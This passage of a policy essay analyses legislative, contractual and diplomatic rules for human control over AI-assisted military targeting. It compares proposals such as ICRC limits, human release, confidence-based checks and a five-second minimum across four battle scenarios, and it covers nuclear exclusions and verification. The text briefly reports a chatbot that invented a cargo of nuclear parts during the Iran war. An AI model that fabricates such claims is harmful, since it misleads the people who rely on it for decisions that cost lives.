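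Kelly had also introduced the idea in the U.S. Senate as a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the committee took substantial parts of it. His bill defines the phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the weapon is working, supervise and stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement. Designers would have to give operators enough information about the system's status and "decision logic" to oversee it, and a way to take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system.

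*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would effectively override a looser directive by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. A statute would outrank any Pentagon policy. But a person who watches the system and can stop it would satisfy Kelly's definition, so nobody would have to approve each strike.

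The effect of Kelly's bill on a theatre fire control system would depend on what the system does. If it recommends strikes, as Maven does, the bill would cover it, because the duties apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to weapons. Officials could no longer avoid every requirement by classing the network as command software. If it shoots down incoming missiles, a separate clause protects its development and use as long as human supervision remains part of the design.

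The bill's certification rule has a gap for systems that choose and strike targets on the ground. DOT&E would have to certify a weapon before fielding only if the weapon can select and engage targets "without human supervision". A network that attacked launchers for three days while an operator watched would not need certification, even if the operator could see very little, though it would still need the senior reviews.

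Kelly's design duties also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers built a network that fires back two seconds after its radar detects a launch, they could argue that a cancel button is not appropriate for that design because nobody could press it in time. Their choice of design would then exempt them from a rule meant to constrain it.

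The requirements for records may achieve more. The system would have to keep the data behind its choice of targets and a log of what its operators did, which would help any later inquiry. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, and operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. These reports would include cases in which software picked a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement but nobody fired. If officers found 50 such errors among 1,000 recommendations, the Pentagon would know that the software was wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, without waiting for a wrong strike.

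All this would give DOT&E much more work. Kelly would have the office test each unsupervised weapon against jamming and deception before certifying it, require new tests after any significant software update, and publish testing standards on a public website within 18 months. The office has already lost most of its staff, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office will probably have to delay weapons or certify them without much checking.

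### No final bill yet

Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 bill by 4 December 2026. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 for a motion to take up the committee's version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

Those close votes are weak evidence of how much support the AI rules had. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats opposed the bill mainly because of the Iran war. Kelly himself voted against it in committee, objecting to its cost and to the president's going to war without Congress. The committee's Republican majority had accepted the AI rules into the draft, although those rules came mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

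Staff from the two armed services committees began negotiating a compromise in September. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the final text could appear within days. Greenberg Traurig lists a proposed robotics command among the unresolved differences, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists total spending, Iran and several other disputes. Neither list includes the rules on human judgement, which could mean that the negotiators have agreed to include them in the final text or have quietly dropped them.

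Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, is not sure that President Trump would sign even a compromise bill. Trump vetoed the bill for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him. If no bill becomes law by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. That would delay the AI rules but might eventually produce stricter ones, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

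### Anthropic's refusal

Freedberg reports that Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorised for classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restriction. In February 2026 the company questioned the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two parallel lawsuits.

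The company's case was mostly about reliability. In its February statement, it argued that current models were not dependable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important to national defence. The Pentagon's technology chief replied that it was not democratic for a company to limit how the military used Claude. On this view, Congress and elected officials decide which weapons are acceptable, and a supplier that disagrees can argue its case to them like anyone else.

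During the Iran war, a chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear parts, which is the kind of failure that Anthropic had in mind. A developer usually knows more about a model's faults than its customers do. That is a reason to warn them, but refusing to sell needs further justification. Sparrow excuses programmers who have disclosed a system's limits in his account of the responsibility gap, and Anthropic could have disclosed its model's limits and left the decision to the Pentagon. Anthropic's best reply is that the people a faulty weapon would kill never received the warning and had no part in the contract.

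Courts have reached different results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

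The majority's concern is serious for fire control because a battery commander needs to know that the software will behave as it did in testing. But any company that updates its models can change how they behave. The concern alone is therefore no reason to treat Anthropic differently from suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms, unless a company's willingness to object is part of the risk.

Anthropic still has some dealings with the government despite the quarrel. Freedberg describes a waiver in NSPM-11 that would cover the National Security Agency's reported use of Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. On 3 December Anthropic was among the companies that met officials to discuss the administration's AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments the White House described after the meeting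 cover outside auditors, board reviews and controls on what models can access, but not targeting.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI's terms, published in February 2026, allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This condition resembles Anthropic's but depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes. Directive 3000.09 already lets a weapon that has passed the required reviews choose targets without an operator's approval. If the department loosened the directive, OpenAI's condition would also loosen. Axios reported in the same month that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted use for all lawful purposes.

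Under these contracts, suppliers leave the limits to the law, which is what the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do. The contracts also show that one company's refusal can achieve little when others sell a similar product. Freedberg reports that the administration started moving to other companies' models soon after the dispute began, and NSPM-11 now orders agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. A supplier that wants to keep its own limits therefore needs a waiver or has to give up the work.

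A refusal like Anthropic's would also leave much of a theatre system unaffected, because assigning interceptors and recognising launchers in images do not require a language model. Anthropic did not object to every use in targeting, since Claude worked inside Maven. A network that fires unless an officer cancels is harder to classify. It counts as autonomous under the directive, but "fully autonomous" usually means that no person is supervising, and here an officer is. If a contract banned only fully autonomous weapons, both sides could be sure they were right about whether it allowed such a network.

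### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text, including those with the most to lose from a strict rule. The argument for consensus is that rules accepted by the United States, Russia and China would cover most of the forces able to build a theatre fire control system. But their diplomats can keep weakening a draft until it permits whatever they plan to build.

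At the September 2026 session, the US and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed from the draft. These included a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a Washington Post report. The two delegations also had a provision on ethics removed, along with the requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably".

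The deleted check on targets would have mattered most for a theatre system. It would have allowed a network that recommends strikes to an officer who examines them, but ruled out one that finds launchers and attacks them by itself. Its effect on missile defence is less clear, because it could have outlawed the automatic modes that ships have used for decades if shooting down a missile counted as a strike. Any navy could reasonably have objected to that. An exception for incoming missiles would have met the objection while keeping the rest of the provision.

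A military reason for removing "reliably" is harder to find, since NSPM-11 itself calls for reliable AI. The US government may have objected less to the standard than to other states using it to judge American weapons.

The convention's review conference in November gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

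Both reactions are fair. The new mandate is an advance because the states agreed to write an instrument after a decade of discussing whether they should. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the experts could spend two years on a text that ends up non-binding.

### Where the main states stand

The United States and Russia have long held that the existing law of war is enough and have resisted a new treaty. China sounds closer to the campaigners. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

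If the ban covers only weapons with all these features, it would cover almost nothing. A theatre fire control system with a working off switch would be acceptable, even if nobody ever used the switch. China could therefore support its own version of a ban and still build a system that chooses targets across a theatre.

British policy already leaves room for software that picks targets within limits set by a commander. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon as it works or by setting its limits beforehand.

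Most other governments want to go further and negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, 163 states voted for this in October 2026 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can stop it from starting talks of its own. Treaty supporters have left the consensus system before, to write the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might produce a clear rule within a few years, but it would not bind these three states, which are the most likely to want a theatre-wide system.

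The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise to test military AI throughout its life, train its users to guard against automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration sets no rule on who approves a strike. Its first version included a commitment to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left that out. The Senate committee's bill would make a similar commitment binding on the United States alone.

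Voluntary commitments can be agreed quickly, and the declaration's promises on testing and training would reduce mistakes if armed forces kept them. But no outside body checks whether they do, and a government can withdraw its promise as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite a directive. The Geneva experts have until late 2028 to produce something firmer, and the US Army wants to field its "autonomous fires" before then.

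## Proposals for how much autonomy to allow

Anyone who writes a rule for these systems, whether in Geneva, Congress or the Pentagon, has to choose what to limit. A rule can limit the targets that software may attack, the purpose of the attack, or its place and time. It can also set out what a person must do before a weapon fires. The proposals are easier to compare when each one faces the same four cases:

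- Twenty sea-skimming missiles fly at a fleet across a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic, and the fleet has about 100 seconds.
- A launcher fires rockets from a road 30 metres from six houses at the edge of a town, and its crew will drive off one to four minutes later.
- A commander wants to destroy 40 mobile launchers hidden in 10,000 square kilometres of farmland and villages, and has three days to do it.
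- Jamming cuts the link to eight armed drones that are looking for enemy radars in an area their commander chose.

### Limits on targets, purpose, place and time

In 2021 the ICRC called for a treaty under which autonomous weapons could attack objects but not people. In a later position paper, it explains that a person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. A warship or a military radar keeps its status much longer. The ICRC would therefore limit targets to objects that are military by nature. This would exclude utility trucks borrowed by soldiers, because civilians may be fleeing in similar ones.

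This limit stops software from choosing people as targets, but the strikes it allows can still kill people. A launcher's crew may be trying to surrender beside it, and a family may be next door. By itself, the limit would permit automatic return fire at the launcher near the six houses.

Another rule would allow automatic fire in defence but not in attack. Directive 3000.09 contains a mild version, since it exempts some supervised defences from senior review, and ARI would exempt time-critical defences from its own proposal. Defenders may have only seconds to react, and an interceptor that hits a missile harms nobody on the other side. But an army could also call return fire "defence" of the base under attack, so the rule is clear only if it defines defence narrowly, as destroying weapons already in flight. Even then, it would not have protected the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003,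 because the software misclassified the jet as a missile.

Limits on area and duration are meant to keep an attack predictable for the commander who orders it. The campaign group Article 36 has argued that control weakens as the area or duration grows, and the ICRC would limit both, along with the number of strikes. The main weakness of the ICRC's proposal is that it gives no figures, because almost any order has some limit and could therefore comply.

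Dividing a hunt into smaller orders also doesn't, by itself, reduce the expected number of wrong strikes. Suppose, using an invented rate, that the software picks one wrong target for every 20,000 square kilometres it watches for an hour. A single order for the whole launcher hunt, covering 10,000 square kilometres for 72 hours, would lead to 36 wrong strikes on average. An order for 100 square kilometres and six hours would lead to an average of 0.03, but the commander would need 1,200 of these orders to cover the same area for the same time, and the total would still be 36. The total would fall only if someone looked at each area again before renewing the order, or stopped the hunt after the first mistakes. A cap on strikes limits errors more directly. If each order allows three strikes, a model that starts to mistake tractors for launchers can hit at most three before a person has to decide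 whether to continue.

The ICRC wants all these limits applied together, along with human supervision where feasible, and would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. It considers this close to current practice. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with someone watching.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects their users cannot understand, predict and explain, and it lists machine-learning weapons among those the ban would probably cover. Read strictly, its proposed treaty would let a ship fire automatically according to written rules, as Aegis does, but might not let it fire based on a neural network's classification, even if the network made fewer mistakes.

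### Limits on the steps that people take

The simplest rule of this kind lets software do everything except release weapons. Admiral Cooper promised as much during the Iran war. The rule keeps most of the gain in speed, because gathering data and drafting plans usually take longer than approving them. But it doesn't require the person who approves a strike to know anything about the target.

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, also reserve the final decision for a person, but they vary the number of checks before it. Their design comes from the US Army War College, with support from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven. It is meant for a war with thousands of targets a day, in which detections would pile up if analysts had to recheck each one. A controller sets the amount of checking for each target from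 two numbers between 0 and 100: the model's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which is set with a dial. A commander might turn the dial down in a crowded city and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In an example that Lowrance and colleagues give, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. That makes four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule for each combination scores the human involvement it needs as 0 (minimum), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (maximum). If the four rules give scores of 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the result is

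$$0.25 \times (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5$$

which means moderate involvement. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 maximum.

At the maximum setting for human control, a person confirms the output of every stage. At the minimum, the software finds the target, chooses the weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly forces by itself. The moderate setting works like the minimum, except that a person must review the output if the confidence or the estimated danger misses a strict threshold. At every setting, a targeting officer makes the final decision. Busy headquarters could pass decisions to quieter ones to keep that step from becoming the new bottleneck.

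Under this design, people spend their time on the doubtful cases, which is sensible if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the model assigns 95 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 detections. If that figure is accurate, 50 are wrong. If engineers trained the model on summer pictures and the battle takes place in winter, 200 might be wrong at the same confidence, and the controller would add no checks. With minimum involvement, the officer who makes the final decision may also be the first person to look at the target. Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the design, but they proposed experiments as a next step.

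ARI wants Congress to require by law that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, so that this minimum would not depend on how a commander sets the system. A commander could waive it for a mission but would have to notify Congress. The rule is mainly meant to preserve some chance for a person to intervene, but it would also make those who want to remove the person justify doing so. ARI would also require suppliers to certify a system before they win a contract, with a record of its training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified.

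The choice of five seconds comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. According to ARI, people understand too little in less than about three seconds, and extra time helps less and less after about seven. One of the studies it cites tested drivers in a simulation of automated driving. A driver can see the traffic, but an officer may need to find out who lives beside a target, which could require checking another database. ARI accepts that five seconds is necessary but not sufficient, and argues that operators cannot properly override a system when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less.

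One operator spending five seconds on each target could lawfully approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. A bill would also have to specify what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. ARI wants human approval to be the default, which suggests that the weapon should wait. If it fired anyway, the law would delay the strike without ensuring that a person had approved it.

### Leaving it to the commander

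Formal proposals for complete discretion are hard to find, and the law of war would still bind a commander who had it. The White House moved some way towards it in NSPM-11 by telling agencies to drop AI suppliers that insist on their own limits. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues think the memorandum's order to update Directive 3000.09 could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Until then, the directive's reviews still apply.

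The case for discretion is that nobody can foresee every battle, and that an enemy can exploit a fixed rule. If drones always hold fire when they lose their link, the enemy has a good reason to jam them. CSIS wants US forces to expand autonomy step by step, though it does not ask for unlimited discretion. It also wants them to move people out of danger, first to remote-control stations and eventually to supervising from on the loop. It cites an F-15E lost over Iran in April 2026, when the operation to rescue two crew members involved 155 aircraft. The example strongly supports using uncrewed aircraft, but it is a weaker argument for automatic targeting because the person who approves a strike can sit far from the front.

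The main weakness of discretion is that the commander who wants speed also decides how much checking is enough. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, argues that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

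### The four cases compared

In the table, "automatic" means software may fire without a person approving that engagement, and "approval" means a person has to approve it first.

| Limit | Salvo at the fleet | Return fire near the town | Hunt for launchers | Drones with no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military objects only | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Defence only | Automatic | Approval | Approval | Hold fire |
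| Area, time and number of strikes | Automatic | Automatic inside the set area | Automatic under short, local orders | Automatic until the order expires |
| All the ICRC limits together | Automatic if predictable and supervised | Approval | Approval wherever civilians are present | Automatic only where no civilians are present |
| Human release | Approval, perhaps once for the raid | Approval | Approval | Hold fire |
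| Measured confidence | Approval after few earlier checks | Approval after many earlier checks | Approval, earlier checks vary | Hold fire |
| Five-second minimum | Automatic (exempt) | At least five seconds, unless waived | At least five seconds, unless waived | Hold fire, unless waived |
| Commander's discretion | Commander decides | Commander decides | Commander decides | Commander decides |

The proposals differ least on the salvo. Even a rule that reserves weapons release for people can work in that case if one approval covers the whole raid. If every shot needs its own approval, a single operator has less than five seconds for each. Lowrance and colleagues wrote their design for strikes on ground targets, so they might not apply it to missile defence at all.

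The proposals differ on return fire because it defends a base by attacking a place where civilians live. ARI's exemption for time-critical defence might cover it, depending on how Congress worded the law. The proposals also impose different delays. In the earlier example of return fire, a 15-second check by software left an 8 per cent chance that the launcher would be gone when the rocket landed. Adding five seconds raises that to 11 per cent, and adding a 30-second look at live video raises it to 25 per cent. The five-second rule adds only three percentage points, but an officer is unlikely to learn much about the houses in that time. Thirty seconds might be enough if a drone is already overhead. Whether to accept the greater chance of missing depends on who is in the houses and what the launcher could still hit.

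In the hunt for the launchers, the proposals differ on whether signing an order counts as deciding on the targets. It counts under limits on area and time, even though the commander has not seen any of the launchers. Under a human-release rule, a person must judge each one. The commander has three days, so requiring approval causes little difficulty for most of the 40 launchers, except those spotted just before they fire or drive away.

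For the drones, the choice is between an attack that nobody can stop and a weapon that the enemy can disable with a jammer. ARI accepts that the case for autonomy is strongest here, but warns that the risk of unintended attacks is also highest. The ICRC would let the drones continue if no civilians are present and the drones can destroy or disable themselves. It cites a 1907 treaty that required naval mines to become harmless in some situations when their users lost control of them.

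Approvals that expire could narrow this disagreement. If an operator had picked out a radar, the drones could attack it during the next 30 minutes even if jamming began, but they could not choose another target. Drones in Ukraine already do something similar in the last seconds of flight. A crewed missile battery needs such a rule less, because its officers can approve shots themselves when they lose contact with headquarters, though without the theatre-wide picture.

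### Nuclear weapons

The most widely supported limit is that software must not decide to use a nuclear weapon, because a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could reverse it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

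Governments agree less about the systems that surround this decision. A year later, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining.

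The resolution covers far more than the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, so a country can vote against it without supporting letting software make that decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote as consistent with Washington's wider opposition to global governance of AI.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have gone further than the 2024 statement when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement included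 the agreement. A three-day hunt for launchers would presumably count as a major action, but a single return shot might not.

As governments have worded it, the nuclear exclusion would change nothing in the four cases, because none of them involves firing a nuclear weapon. But a conventional theatre system could still attack the enemy's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a radar that tracks conventional missiles may also warn of a nuclear attack. A drone's camera cannot show which warhead is inside a launcher. Suppose one in ten of the launchers in the hunt carries a nuclear missile. The chance of hitting at least one of these in $n$ successful strikes is about

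$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

or 65 per cent after ten strikes and 88 per cent after twenty. The enemy might conclude that the attacker was trying to disarm it, and use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

Planners can forbid strikes on known nuclear bases and warning radars, but they may not know which mobile launchers carry nuclear missiles. A wider exclusion would require a senior person to approve every strike on a type of launcher or radar that might serve nuclear forces. Against an enemy with many dual-use missiles, this would rule out hunting them automatically and slow some of the strikes that commanders most want to speed up. The person approving a strike can't see inside the launcher either, but can ask what intelligence services know about the unit and decide whether destroying one launcher is worth the risk of nuclear war.

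### What an outsider could verify

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, as the ICRC notes, provided each submunition is designed to engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. An inspector can take such a weapon apart and count the submunitions. Some limits on autonomous weapons could also be physical. For example, the number of missiles a drone carries limits how many targets it can strike, and its fuel limits how long it can search.

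Inspectors could only partly verify a ban on targeting people in this way. They could look for small warheads suited to killing individuals, but a software update could enable a drone that recognises lorries to recognise people as well. A rule limiting automatic fire to defence is also hard to verify, because US warships fire interceptors and cruise missiles from the same launch cells. Outsiders can see where and when strikes land, but they can check these against limits on area and duration only if a government discloses the limits, and few commanders would announce their search areas to the enemy.

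Rivals would have to take each other's compliance with rules about human approval, measured confidence or a five-second minimum almost entirely on trust, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it. Congress could check more, for example by comparing time-stamped logs with the five-second rule. Logs could also reveal that an officer had approved 200 strikes in 20 minutes. The certification that ARI proposes would give auditors known failures to test for. To check the confidence-based design, auditors would need the commander's dial settings and independent measurements of the model's accuracy, while full discretion sets no rule for anyone to verify.

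Rival governments could deposit sealed logs with a neutral body, which would open them after a disputed strike. This would help an inquiry but would not reveal a second system that kept no logs.

The US–China promises have no such arrangement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding. In September 2026 the two countries had also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats these steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. The channel could still help if software struck a nuclear launcher by mistake and one government had only minutes to convince the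 other that the strike was unintended.

The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies have fielded a weapon, because no state then has to give up something it already relies on. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an example. This argument is strongest for weapons that choose people as targets. It does not apply to automatic missile defence, which armies already use, and it applies only partly to hunting missile launchers, because armies already have software that finds targets and could let it fire by removing the approval step.
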